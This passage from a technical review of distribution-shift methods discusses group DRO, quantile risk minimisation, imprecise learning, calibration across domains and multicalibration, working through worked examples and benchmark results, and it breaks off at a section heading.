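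To remedy this, they restrict the set with groups, so that the weights of all patients in a group rise or fall together. The worst case can then no longer raise the weights of only the patients a model gets wrong. On Adult, a dataset for predicting income, they let the balance of the two classes shift. The worst-case error was 30.4% for both ERM and plain DRO, but 19.1% for DRO with groups. Ordinary error rose from 15.3% to 18.7%. Groups did not always help. On the satellite dataset Satimage, the worst-case error stayed almost the same (39.5% and 39.6%), while ordinary error rose from 25.2% to 32.2%.

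Newer results on the Adult dataset are consistent with the theory. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) used training and test data with different mixes of education levels. Worst-group accuracy was 8% for ERM, 3% for plain DRO and 56% for group DRO.

### Success in a chosen share of domains

Group DRO can still be too pessimistic, because a single unusual hospital determines the choice of model. Model B has a lower error at hospital 3, but it nearly doubles the error at hospital 2 and more than doubles it at hospital 1. Few developers would want that if hospitals like the third are rare.

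Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, propose a compromise. They treat domains as random draws from a distribution over domains and ask for good performance with a chosen probability α. Quantile risk minimisation looks for the model f with the smallest t such that

Pr(R_e(f) ≤ t) ≥ α

where R_e(f) is the model's expected loss in a randomly drawn domain e. Setting α = 0.5 minimises the median, which selects model A. Setting α = 1 gives the worst case and selects model B.

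Data from three hospitals gives little information about the worst tenth of all hospitals, so the practical algorithm, EQRM, fits a smooth curve to the known losses and reads the quantile off the curve. With a Gaussian curve, the quantile is the mean plus z standard deviations, where z = 1.28 for α = 0.9. This gives 0.207 + 1.28 × 0.168 = 0.42 for model A and 0.227 + 1.28 × 0.012 = 0.24 for model B. Model A's estimate is higher than its error at any known hospital, so the method allows for new hospitals where the model does worse. As α approaches 1, z grows without limit and training increasingly favours models that do equally well everywhere.

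EQRM does much better than group DRO on ColoredMNIST, where the task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Red digits belong to the lower class 80% of the time in one training domain and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test domain. Shape gives the right answer 75% of the time in all three. ERM scored 27.9%, group DRO 29.0% and EQRM 71.4%, close to the 72.1% of a network trained on grey digits. Group DRO fails because it considers only mixtures of the two training domains, and the test domain is not one of them. In every such mixture, red digits belong to the lower class 80% to 90% of the time, so relying on colour looks safe. EQRM needed some ordinary training first, and scored only 53.4% without it.

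Eastwood and colleagues also used iWildCam, a dataset for recognising 182 animal species in pictures from automatic cameras. Each camera is a domain, with 243 for training and 48 for testing. The table shows the loss on the test cameras.

| Method | Mean | 90th percentile | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| Group DRO | 1.73 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
| EQRM, α = 0.5 | 1.11 | 2.15 | 4.11 |
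| EQRM, α = 0.9 | 0.98 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| EQRM, α = 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

Group DRO, which trains for the worst known camera, did worse than ERM even on the worst unseen camera. On OGB-MolPCBA, a dataset of molecules with more than 40,000 test domains, EQRM with α = 0.99 cut the worst loss from 16.04 to 7.16 while the mean barely changed. On DomainBed, whose datasets have only four or six domains each, the differences were small. Average accuracy was 63.3% for ERM, 60.9% for group DRO, 64.1% for EQRM and 64.6% for CORAL, an older method that doesn't use quantiles.

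In theory, the estimated quantile approaches the true one as the data grow. Adding patients at each hospital makes the estimated losses more accurate, but α becomes more accurate only with more hospitals. With few domains, α is better understood as a setting for how cautious the model should be than as a probability.

The guarantee also requires the known and future domains to be independent draws from the same distribution. Eastwood and colleagues suggest approximating this by choosing 100 US hospitals at random, training on their data, and deploying the model at all US hospitals. The model should then succeed at roughly a share α of them. They concede that real hospitals are not independent, since the hospitals share funders and suppliers, and that hospitals opened later could fall outside the guarantee. But the method doesn't require assuming any particular type of shift.

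### Leaving the choice to the user

Someone still has to choose α before training. Singh, Chau and colleagues (2024), in *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning*, argue that the doctor who uses the model should often make this choice, rather than the engineer who builds it, and that the engineer may be unable to ask the doctor. Their method postpones the choice until deployment.

They represent the engineer's ignorance by a credal set, a closed and usually convex set of probability distributions. (In a convex set, every mixture of two members is also a member.) The engineer does not say which member is more likely. One model is preferable to another only if its expected loss is at least as low under every distribution in the set. Models A and B are therefore incomparable, because A is better at hospitals 1 and 2 and B is better at hospital 3. The rule would eliminate a model with errors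 of 0.23, 0.24 and 0.30, because B has a lower error at every hospital.

Singh and colleagues deliberately depart from Eastwood and colleagues by refusing to assign probabilities to domains. They cite the statistician Peter Walley's argument that a probability distribution over distributions reduces to a single distribution, which brings back the assumption they wanted to avoid. The argument is stronger against averaging over domains than against using quantiles, because averaging discards the differences between hospitals, while a quantile of their losses depends on those differences.

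The user chooses between the models by setting λ, a degree of risk aversion between 0 and 1. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) then averages the losses over the worst 1 − λ share of domains. This is the ordinary average at λ = 0 and approaches the worst-case loss as λ approaches 1. At λ = 1/3, model A scores (0.12 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.26 and model B scores 0.23, so B is better. The choice switches from A to B at λ = 1/6, so B is the better choice even for a mildly cautious doctor.

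The engineer trains one network that takes both the patient's data and λ as inputs. At each training step, the algorithm looks for a change to the parameters that improves the criterion for some values of λ without worsening it for others. The doctor then sets λ, and the network's answer for the same patient may differ depending on the value chosen.

Singh and colleagues measured maximum regret, the largest gap, over all values of λ, between a model's score and the best achievable score. To predict hourly bike rentals, they trained on one year's four seasons and tested on the next year's. Maximum regret was 4.81 for average-case training, 0.66 for worst-case training and 0.42 for their method. They also ran a version of ColoredMNIST with ten training domains, most of which had a similar link between colour and label. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

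| Method | Colour link as in most training domains | No colour link | Colour link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 96.1 | 59.2 | 28.3 |
| Group DRO | 54.1 | 64.5 | 75.5 |
| EQRM | 67.8 | 69.1 | 72.1 |
| Imprecise learning | 95.8 | 69.5 | 70.3 |

Imprecise learning is near the top in every column, but this depends on choosing λ to suit the domain. Its score in the familiar domain comes from λ = 0 and its other two from λ near 1. A user who chose λ = 0 in the reversed domain would presumably do about as badly as with ERM. The method therefore works best for users who know something about the domain they will use it in. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that users may struggle to state their risk aversion, and that training for all values of λ takes more computing.

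Their bound limits how far the network falls short of the best model for the λ the user chooses. This gap shrinks as the engineer uses more data per domain and samples more values of λ in training. But the criterion involves only the training domains, so the bound gives no guarantee for a hospital unlike all of them. The proof also assumes that the criterion is linear in the losses, which CVaR generally is not, because the losses determine which domains it averages.

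### What a credal set can guarantee

*Credal Learning Theory* (Caprio, Sultana and colleagues, 2024) studies what can be proved about a new distribution, assuming it belongs to a credal set built from earlier datasets. One way to build the set is to fit a distribution to each dataset and include all their mixtures. A more cautious way is to let a share ε of each distribution be arbitrary. With ε = 0.1, model A's worst error would be 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 = 0.46 and model B's would be 0.316. Both errors are higher than they would be with ε = 0, but model B's is still lower than model A's.

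Their simplest theorem concerns a finite collection of models, at least one of which never errs on the new distribution. Someone picks the model with the fewest errors on n labelled examples from that distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, its true error is at most

(log K + log(1/δ)) / n

where K is the number of models that do badly under at least one of the set's extreme distributions, meaning those that are not mixtures of others. The classical bound has the same form, but counts all the models instead of K, and it requires no credal set. In a synthetic test with 100 models, ten examples and δ = 0.05, K was 86. The bound improved only from 0.760 to 0.745, because the logarithm hardly notices the difference between 86 and 100.

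This theorem does not yet cover domain generalisation, because it relies on labelled examples from the new distribution. If the model moves to a different distribution in the set, Caprio and colleagues add the set's diameter to the bound. The diameter is the largest difference in probability that two members can assign to the same event. Model A errs on 10% of patients at hospital 1 and 40% at hospital 3, so the diameter of any set containing both hospitals is at least 0.30. In the synthetic test, the extreme distributions were Gaussians centred on −5, 0 and 5, which hardly overlap, so the diameter is almost 1 and the bound does not rule out the model being wrong every time. When the centres were −0.1, 0 and 0.1, the diameter was about 0.08, and with 100 examples the total bound was a more useful 0.155.

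The theory also assumes that the new distribution lies in the set. Caprio and colleagues leave proving how likely that is to future work, and they have not yet tested their results on real data. Cuzzolin (2024), in *Generalising realisability in statistical learning theory under epistemic uncertainty*, tried to extend the classical proof more directly and found that one step fails. That step relies on a perfect model making no mistakes on the training data, but in a credal set, a model that is perfect under one distribution may err on data from another. Cuzzolin suggests stronger assumptions that would repair the step but leaves the general case unsolved.

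### Drawing the set in the right place

Recent work tries to make the sets for group DRO more realistic. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) examines shifts within a group, which mixtures of fixed groups cannot represent. When the mix of species in the minority group of Waterbirds changed, most existing methods lost worst-group accuracy, and one, PDE, lost about 34.7%. The paper's method lets each group's distribution vary as well as its share, and its accuracy stayed high. A similar idea raised worst-group accuracy from 56% to 61% in the income study, although the reported margins of error were four and six points.

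Another difficulty is that developers may not know the groups. Group DRO requires a group label for every training and validation example (*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, 2026). But estimated groups may be good enough. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) adapts large pretrained networks for spreadsheet-like data. Across five benchmarks, its method averaged 72.6% worst-group accuracy with estimated groups and 73.7% with the true ones, while group DRO with the true ones averaged 71.8%. However, the method did badly in one case, and the paper suggests that the estimated groups may not have matched those used for evaluation.

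Even with the right groups, robust training is designed to reduce loss, not to make confidence well calibrated. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) compares robust training with calibration using conformal prediction, which gives each case a set of labels intended to contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. In its comparison, the choice of calibration rule did more than robust training to maintain that probability in the worst group.

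## Does calibration in several domains remove spurious correlations?

Wald and colleagues use calibration to make the model itself more robust. They argue that if a model's probabilities are correct in each training domain separately, the model has probably stopped relying on features whose relationship to the label changes between domains. If so, calibration should make the model more accurate in new domains, as well as making its confidence more reliable.

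### Calibrated in every domain at once

For a yes-or-no question, let f(X) be the probability of illness that the model gives a patient. The model is calibrated in every training domain if, for each domain e and each value p that it outputs there,

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p, domain e) = p

Calibration in each domain is stricter than calibration on pooled data, where illness rates of 85% at one hospital and 95% at another can average to the predicted 90%.

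Invariance is a weaker property. It requires each output to go with the same illness rate in every domain, even if that rate differs from the output. If 70% of patients with an output of 0.9 are ill at each hospital, the model is overconfident but invariant, and replacing 0.9 with 0.7 would calibrate it at both. If the rate is 85% at one hospital and 95% at the other, no single replacement value is right for both.

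Wald and colleagues prove in their Lemma 1 that if a classifier is invariant, a single function applied to its outputs can calibrate it in all training domains without increasing its squared error in any of them. Conversely, a classifier that is calibrated in all training domains is invariant. They define a spurious correlation as a failure of invariance, so calibration in the training domains rules out spurious correlations there almost by definition. It is less obvious that this holds in domains the model has never seen.

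### Two bits, three domains

In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) reduce ColoredMNIST to two input bits, one for the digit's shape and one for its colour. The shape bit disagrees with the label 25% of the time in every domain, while the colour bit disagrees with it 10% and 20% of the time in the two training domains and 90% of the time at test. The two classes are equally common, and the two bits err independently.

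The table compares four predictors, with all figures in percentages. The predictor that uses both bits gives the best possible probabilities for the pooled training data. It has two rows because its confidence depends on whether the bits agree.

| Predictor | Confidence | Right in training domain 1 | Right in training domain 2 | Right at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
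| Shape only | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Colour only | 85 | 90 | 80 | 10 |
| Both bits, when they agree | 94 | 96 | 92 | 25 |
| Both bits, when they disagree | 65 | 75 | 57 | 4 |

The predictor that uses both bits always follows colour, so its overall accuracy is 90%, 80% and 10%. Only the constant predictor and the shape predictor are calibrated in both training domains. The constant predictor is useless, so a training method has to optimise for accuracy as well as calibration, and it will then select the shape predictor.

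Wald and colleagues point out that a model calibrated in several domains is also calibrated in any linear combination of them, even one with negative weights, provided that the result is a valid distribution. This is why calibration in the training domains protects the model in a domain where the colour link is reversed. Here, the test distribution is 8 times the second training distribution minus 7 times the first, since 8 × 20% − 7 × 10% = 90%. Group DRO lacks this protection because its mixture weights cannot be negative.

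The large weights also magnify small errors. The colour predictor's confidence is 5 points too low in one training domain and 5 points too high in the other, but 75 points too high at test (8 × 5 + 7 × 5). Developers who use calibration as a warning sign may therefore need to detect gaps of only a few points, which takes plenty of data from each domain.

### What the theorem proves

Theorem 1 extends the idea to models with many features. It assumes that all features are Gaussian given the diagnosis. The invariant features have the same distribution at every hospital, while the means and covariances of the spurious ones vary. The classifier is linear, meaning it converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability.

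Wald and colleagues prove that if such a classifier is calibrated in more than twice as many training domains as there are spurious features, its weights on the spurious features are all zero. The classifier is then also calibrated in every other domain of this kind. The training domains must be in general position, which excludes coincidences such as several hospitals having identical distributions.

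A case with one feature of each type shows how the proof works. Suppose that the invariant feature averages +1 in ill patients and −1 in healthy ones, with a variance of 1, and that the classifier gives it a weight of 1. At hospital i, the spurious feature averages +mᵢ in ill patients and −mᵢ in healthy ones, with a variance of vᵢ, and its weight is w. How strongly a given score points to illness then depends on the ratio

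(1 + w × mᵢ) / (1 + w² × vᵢ)

The numerator is the average score of ill patients, and the denominator is the variance of the score. For a score to mean the same thing at every hospital, this ratio must be the same at all of them, which is always true when w = 0.

With only two hospitals, a non-zero weight can also allow calibration. If m = 1 and v = 1 at hospital A, and m = 2 and v = 2 at hospital B, then w = 1 gives ratios of 2/2 and 3/3, so the classifier can be calibrated at both hospitals while relying on the spurious feature as much as on the invariant one. At hospital C, where m = −1 and v = 1, the same weight gives a ratio of 0, and doctors learn nothing from the score. But if hospital C is one of the training domains, only w = 0 makes all three ratios equal. Each further domain adds an equation without adding an unknown weight, so with enough domains only zero weights satisfy all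 the equations.

A second theorem covers regression with features that cause the outcome. In this setting, a model calibrated in enough domains must have the true causal weights.

### Where the proof does not reach

The small number of domains is a serious limitation. Wald and colleagues train their tumour model on data from four hospitals. That would be enough to remove one spurious feature, but a deep network may use hundreds. The theorems also assume linear models and unlimited data, so Wald and colleagues describe them as motivation for their methods rather than a full justification.

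Another assumption is that the domain does not affect the label directly, which excludes differences between domains in how common a disease is. Suppose a tissue feature is right 75% of the time in both ill and healthy patients at two hospitals. If half the patients at the first hospital are ill, a patient there who tests positive has a 75% chance of being ill, but if only 20% are ill at the second, the chance there is 43%. No model that uses this feature alone is calibrated at both hospitals, so a strict calibration requirement would rule out a feature that is equally accurate at both.

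A flexible network can satisfy the requirement and still use a spurious feature if it can tell which domain each image came from. Suppose the images in the two-bit example also revealed their domain. A network could then predict from colour, with 90% confidence in one training domain and 80% in the other. It would be perfectly calibrated in both and more accurate there than the shape predictor, but only 10% accurate at test time. This could happen with tissue images, since their stains can reveal which hospital they came from.

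### Invariant risk minimisation and its shortcut

In 2019, Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM), another way to find stable features. It splits a model into a representation Φ, which extracts features, and a classifier w, which turns them into a prediction. IRM looks for a representation for which the same classifier is best in every training domain. Kamath and colleagues show that, for the usual losses, this holds exactly when the average label for each value of Φ is the same in every domain. If Φ is the model's output, this requirement is the invariance condition in Lemma 1.

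Solving this problem exactly is hard, because testing a representation means finding the best classifier for it in each domain. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes w at 1 and adds a penalty to the loss L in each domain:

sum over domains e of [ L_e(Φ) + λ × (slope of L_e(w × Φ) at w = 1)² ]

The penalty is zero when slightly scaling all the outputs up or down would not reduce the loss in any domain. This is a single condition on the average in each domain, so overconfidence at one output value can cancel underconfidence at another. Calibration has to hold at every output value.

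In the two-bit example above, the idealised form of IRMv1 with an unlimited penalty still finds the shape predictor. But Kamath and colleagues show that it fails when shape is wrong 10% of the time and colour is wrong 20% of the time in one training domain and 25% in the other. When colour is wrong 90% of the time at test, the predictor it selects has the following confidence and accuracy, in per cent.

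| | Confidence | Right in training domain 1 | Right in training domain 2 | Right at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour agree | 97.8 | 97.3 | 96.4 | 50.0 |
| Shape and colour disagree | 64.7 | 69.2 | 75.0 | 98.8 |

In each training domain, slight overconfidence in the top row offsets underconfidence in the bottom row. This predictor always follows shape, so it is right 90% of the time in all three domains. Its confidence is unreliable at test, where it is most confident in the cases it gets wrong half the time. Its squared loss there is 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for the shape predictor. More training domains do not help if colour is wrong less than 28% of the time in each of them. A calibration requirement would exclude this predictor, because its confidence does not match its accuracy in either training domain.

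IRM is also sensitive to sampling error. Kamath and colleagues took a case with three training domains where IRM works and changed the error rates by at most half a percentage point, as might happen in a finite sample. After this change, the only invariant predictor was a constant. Exact calibration in every domain is just as unrealistic with finite data, so practical methods can only aim for approximate calibration.

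Differences in measurement noise can also cause failure. In *Invariant Correlation of Representation with Label*, Jin, Mu and colleagues (2024) added different amounts of noise to the two training domains. With a large enough penalty, IRMv1 and VREx (which tries to equalise the loss across domains) then both gave the constant predictor. They did not test calibration methods, but these probably have the same weakness. A reading from a noisier scanner is weaker evidence of disease, so even a model that uses the right feature will not be calibrated on both scanners. The paper's own method equalises the correlation between output and label, which independent noise does not change.

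### Three ways to use the idea

Wald and colleagues' simplest method chooses among existing models. The developer first recalibrates each candidate, since a simple correction can fix some badly calibrated models, and then sets a minimum accuracy to exclude useless constant predictors. From the remaining candidates, the developer picks the one with the lowest average ECE across the training domains.

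They tested this on 300 networks trained on ColoredMNIST with ERM, IRMv1 or their own penalty. Average ECE correlated with test accuracy at −0.92, and the IRMv1 penalty at −0.59. Choosing the network with the best validation accuracy gave 85.4% in the training domains but 11.0% at test. Choosing the network with the lowest average ECE, among those above a minimum validation accuracy, gave 65.0% at test, but only when that minimum was below 75%, the most that shape alone can achieve. With a higher minimum, test accuracy fell sharply. Developers who see 85% in the training domains would have to accept a loss of ten points or more there without knowing how low to set the minimum.

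The second method, robust isotonic regression, corrects the outputs of a trained model. Ordinary isotonic regression fits a function z that never decreases, choosing it to minimise the squared error between corrected outputs and labels. Wald and colleagues' "naive" version pools the data from all domains. Their robust version minimises the error in the worst domain:

min over z of [ max over domains e of (1/Nₑ) × Σᵢ (z(fₑ,ᵢ) − yₑ,ᵢ)² ]

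Here fₑ,ᵢ is the model's output for patient i in domain e, and Nₑ is the number of patients there.

Unlike temperature scaling, this correction can change a model's answers. Say a tumour model gives 20 patches a probability of 0.6, but only 8 of them contain tumour. The correction lowers 0.6 to 0.4, so the label changes from tumour to healthy and the number of right answers rises from 8 to 12. This has the same effect as raising the decision threshold above 0.6. The correction can merge neighbouring outputs but never reverse their order, so a model that ranks patches by stain will still do so afterwards. Any gain in accuracy therefore comes from a better threshold, not from removing a spurious feature.

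The third method can change the features a model uses. CLOvE, short for "calibration loss over environments", adds a calibration penalty to the training loss. For each domain, the penalty is

(1/m²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (cᵢ − pᵢ)(cⱼ − pⱼ) × k(pᵢ, pⱼ)

where m is the number of examples, pᵢ is the confidence of answer i, and cᵢ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The kernel k is 1 for two answers with equal confidence and shrinks as their confidences move apart. Suppose the model gives ten answers with 90% confidence. If nine are right, the differences add up to zero and so does the penalty. If six are right, they add up to −3, and the penalty is (−3/10)² = 0.09. CLOvE adds up the penalties from all domains, and with unlimited data the total is zero only if the model is calibrated in every one.

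Calibration penalties need data that the network has not already memorised. A network that fits its training set perfectly is right about every training image with nearly 100% confidence, so it looks calibrated in every training domain, whatever features it uses. *Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) proves a related result for linear classifiers with far more features than training examples. On some problems, any method that separates the training data perfectly, by some margin, is very likely to do no better than chance in some domain, while a method that does not fit the data perfectly can succeed. In the paper's model, calibration in several domains, like other common forms of invariance, requires giving no weight to the spurious direction.

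### Results on real data

Wald and colleagues tested their methods on four WILDS datasets. In FMoW, models identify land use from satellite images, and the score is accuracy in the worst region. In Camelyon17, the dataset of tumour patches, the score is accuracy at an unseen fifth hospital. In CivilComments, models classify online comments as toxic or not, and the domains are defined by the demographic groups the comments mention. In PovertyMap, models estimate wealth in unseen African countries from satellite images, and the score is the correlation between estimated and measured wealth. The table shows results for models first trained with ERM, averaged over four runs.

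| Dataset | Original | Pooled isotonic | Robust isotonic | CLOvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW, % | 32.6 | 33.1 | 37.2 | 44.2 |
| Camelyon17, % | 66.7 | 71.2 | 71.2 | 75.8 |
| CivilComments, % | 63.7 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 80.4 |
| PovertyMap, correlation | 0.832 | 0.827 | 0.834 | – |

The FMoW results give the best support for calibrating in several domains. Pooled calibration added only half a point, while the robust version added 4.6 points and CLOvE added 11.5. CLOvE also added 8 to 11 points to models first trained with IRMv1 or CORAL, and the results varied little between runs.

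The results on the other datasets are less convincing. On CivilComments, pooled calibration, which ignores the domains, accounts for 13.3 of the 16.7 points. The test comments mention the same groups as the training comments, so the shift is a change in the mix of known domains. On PovertyMap, the scores barely changed, although robust calibration raised a weaker model trained with IRMv1 from 0.735 to 0.815. CLOvE needs a classification task, so Wald and colleagues could not use it there.

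On Camelyon17, pooled calibration produces half of CLOvE's gain, and the robust version adds nothing further. The gain from pooled calibration is puzzling, because data from the old hospitals do not show where the threshold should be at the new one. Some of the gain may be luck. The original model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 14.4 points between runs, so an average over four runs is uncertain by about 7 points.

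CLOvE may also benefit from how Wald and colleagues apply it. They train a new network with three hidden layers on the original model's features, using validation data that the original model wasn't trained on. Their tables compare this network with the original model and the two isotonic corrections, but not with the same new layers trained on the same data without the calibration penalty, so they don't separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of retraining.

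### Stains and batch normalisation

Much of the accuracy lost on Camelyon17 may have little to do with spurious correlations. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales activations by their mean and standard deviation. During training, these statistics come from the current batch of images. At test time, the network normally uses running averages stored during training, which are wrong for images from a hospital with a different stain.

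Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) tested this with a ResNet-20 in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, a paper mainly about Bayesian methods. Using the statistics of each test batch instead of the stored ones eliminated both the accuracy gap between familiar and unseen hospitals and the large differences between runs. They concluded that Camelyon17 was less interesting for a fair comparison under shift and left it out of their main evaluation.

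Wald and colleagues used a different network, a DenseNet-121, so this result may not apply to their model. But DenseNets also use batch normalisation, and their original model showed the same large variation between runs, so CLOvE may have been partly compensating for bad normalisation. The two remedies also need different data. Batch statistics require several images from the new hospital at once, whereas CLOvE uses only data from known hospitals.

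### Independent tests

Few independent tests of the calibration methods appear to exist. *Evaluating the Performance of the Model Selection with Average ECE* (Liu, 2022), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested the two simplest methods on synthetic data. The data follow the Gaussian model of Theorem 1, which favours the methods.

Liu generated 200 datasets with four training and four unseen domains. Pooled isotonic calibration raised average accuracy on the unseen domains by 3.2 points for logistic regression, 2.1 for linear support vector machines, 1.5 for neural networks and 0.5 for AdaBoost. It made no significant difference for the other three types of classifier. Logistic regression's ranking of cases also improved, by 3.8 points on a standard measure. Isotonic calibration never reverses the order of two cases, so it can improve a ranking only by creating ties.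 The gains may therefore come partly from something else, such as the calibration software retraining the classifier.

The evidence for selecting models by ECE is stronger. Liu trained 400 networks that differed only in their random starting points on each of three datasets. Average ECE across the training domains correlated with accuracy on unseen domains at −0.84, −0.64 and −0.70, while validation accuracy correlated with it at between 0.31 and 0.37. All three datasets had fewer training domains than Theorem 1 requires, so ECE can be a useful guide even when the theorem does not apply.

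As Liu trained on more domains, accuracy on unseen ones rose for every type of classifier. Adding the same amount of data from a single domain instead made logistic regression and neural networks worse, presumably because they learned to rely more on that domain's spurious features.

Yoshida and Naganuma (2024), in *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration*, asked whether methods designed for invariance also produce similar calibration across domains. On ColoredMNIST, they mostly did. IRMv1 and three of its variants were about as well calibrated at test as in training, while ERM was overconfident at test. Strengthening the IRMv1 penalty improved calibration further.

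They also used rotated digits, PACS, and VLCS, which contains photos from four collections. They stopped training early so that the methods would have similar accuracy on the unseen domain, then measured how much ECE varied between domains. The table gives averages over the three datasets.

| Method | Accuracy on the unseen domain, % | Variance of ECE across domains |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.4 | 13.4 |
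| IRMv1 | 78.1 | 31.1 |
| IB-IRM | 76.8 | 9.4 |
| IRM Game | 76.7 | 9.2 |
| Bayesian IRM | 75.0 | 20.2 |
| PAIR | 75.5 | 17.0 |

IRMv1 had the highest accuracy and the least even calibration across domains. IB-IRM, which also limits the variance of the features, was the most evenly calibrated on rotated digits and VLCS, but not on PACS. Networks with similar accuracy on unseen domains can therefore differ greatly in how evenly they are calibrated. Yoshida and Naganuma deliberately kept the accuracies similar, so their experiments could not test whether calibrating more evenly would raise accuracy.

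Equal ECE across domains also does not establish invariance, because ECE doesn't distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence. The colour predictor in the two-bit example has an ECE of 5 points in both training domains, but it is underconfident in one and overconfident in the other. Yoshida and Naganuma assume that networks are overconfident everywhere, which would rule this case out.

On the three more varied datasets, they found a trade-off between accuracy and calibration on the unseen domain. These results may differ from those on ColoredMNIST because the kind of shift is different. In ColoredMNIST, the link between a misleading feature and the label changes across domains, which calibration in several domains can detect. In PACS, the main difficulty is an unfamiliar style, and a network can be well calibrated on photos, cartoons and sketches without having learned to recognise a painted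 dog.

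## Can calibration on known data bound the error on unseen data?

Wald and colleagues' main theorem requires several training domains and a linear model. Other theorems bound the error on a different population given calibration on the known data, which may come from a single domain. Most of them require a stricter form of calibration than the ordinary one.

### Calibration within groups

Suppose a hospital treats two groups of patients in equal numbers, and 80% of group A and 20% of group B have a disease. A model that gives every patient a probability of 0.5 is calibrated, because half of all patients are ill. At a second hospital, the two groups have the same disease rates, but 90% of patients belong to group A. The overall rate there is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, but the model still gives everyone 0.5.

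A better model gives group A a 0.8 probability of illness and group B a 0.2 probability. It is calibrated at both hospitals, and would be at any other hospital where the groups have these rates of illness. It is also more useful, since calling group A ill and group B healthy is right 80% of the time.

The better model is multicalibrated with respect to the two groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration in 2018 to protect minority groups from biased predictions. As Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, write the condition, a model f satisfies

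E[(Y − f(X)) × h(X) | f(X) = v] = 0, for every output v and every h in H

where H is a family of grouping functions. If h is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, the condition is calibration within that group. The groups may overlap, as women and people over 70 do. If h is 1 for everyone, the condition is ordinary calibration. The constant model passes that test but fails for group A, where the average of Y − f(X) is 0.3.

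A grouping function can also weight some patients more than others. This connects multicalibration to distribution shift, because a change in the mix of patients amounts to reweighting them.

### Universal adaptability

Let w(x) be the density of patients of type x at the new hospital divided by their density at the old one. In the example, w is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 for group A and 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 for group B. Under covariate shift, where the disease rate for each type of patient stays the same,

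E_new[Y − f(X)] = E_old[w(X) × (Y − f(X))]

For the constant model, the right-hand side is 0.5 × 1.8 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.24, which is the gap between 0.74 and 0.5. If the family H contains w, multicalibration on the old data makes this gap zero, even if the developers don't know which w will apply.

*Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to estimate averages in new populations. The standard method, propensity scoring, estimates w from unlabelled data and reweights the old data to match the new population. Analysts have to repeat this for every new population. Kim and colleagues prove that a single multicalibrated model does nearly as well. The error in its estimated average is at most that of propensity scoring, plus the model's remaining multicalibration error, plus a term for how badly the family describes the true w. Their proof needs only multiaccuracy,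 a weaker condition that need not hold at each output v separately.

They build such a model with a procedure called MCBoost, which fits a regression to predict the current model's errors from the inputs. If the regression finds a pattern, MCBoost corrects the model and repeats the process until no pattern remains.

One test of this used two US health surveys with different mixes of participants. A model trained on the first survey estimated 15-year mortality in the second. The table gives the size of the error in percentage points.

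| Population | First survey's average | Propensity scoring | Random forest | Multicalibrated forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10.1 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 1.8 |
| Aged 75 and over | 4.2 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| Hispanic | 8.2 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 1.6 |

The ordinary forest already performed well overall, but it estimated mortality at about 8% for the youngest group, where the true figure was 2%. Multicalibration reduced the error in all of the 12 demographic groups except the oldest.

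The choice of family matters a great deal. In another experiment, Kim and colleagues estimated voter turnout after artificially shifting the population. Multicalibration with decision trees worked when a decision tree had also generated the shift, but left considerable errors when the shift followed a logistic formula. Ye and Li (2026) prove similar results under weaker assumptions in *Multicalibration Boosting*, and likewise conclude that success depends on how well the learned functions represent w. They also find that multicalibration can reduce accuracy unless the developer stops the boosting early.

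These guarantees also concern only the average outcome, so individual predictions can be wrong in ways that cancel out. *HappyMap*, a 2023 paper, extends the approach to prediction and to uncertainty estimates. Errors in a rare group can also matter much more if that group becomes common. If group A made up 1% of the old patients and 90% of the new ones, an error of 5 points in that group would move the old average by 0.05 points and the new one by 4.5. If the new hospital uses a stain that no old hospital used, w is infinite and the argument doesn't apply.

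### Near-optimal predictions under covariate shift

Wu and colleagues extend the guarantee from averages to individual predictions. They prove that, under covariate shift, a multicalibrated model's mean squared error in the new population exceeds the best possible model's by at most 3γ, where γ is a tolerance the developer chooses.

The family H must meet two conditions for the theorem to hold. First, multiplying any function in H by any density ratio that might arise must give another function in H. Second, if the best possible model beats a constant by more than γ on some sizeable set of patients, a function in H must do so too. The second condition is the source of the accuracy, because any pattern missing from the model then appears as miscalibration in some group, and correcting it improves the predictions.

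The theorem requires a multicalibration error of at most γ⁶ / (256m²) for a model with m distinct outputs. With ten outputs and γ = 0.01, it guarantees a squared error within 0.03 of the best possible, but only if the multicalibration error is below 4 × 10⁻¹⁷, which no realistic dataset could confirm. A looser γ of 0.1 makes the guarantee worthless, because it allows an excess squared error of 0.3, and a model that always outputs 0.5 never has a squared error above 0.25. The theorem explains why multicalibration can help, but developers can't use it to certify a model.

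### When the labels change too

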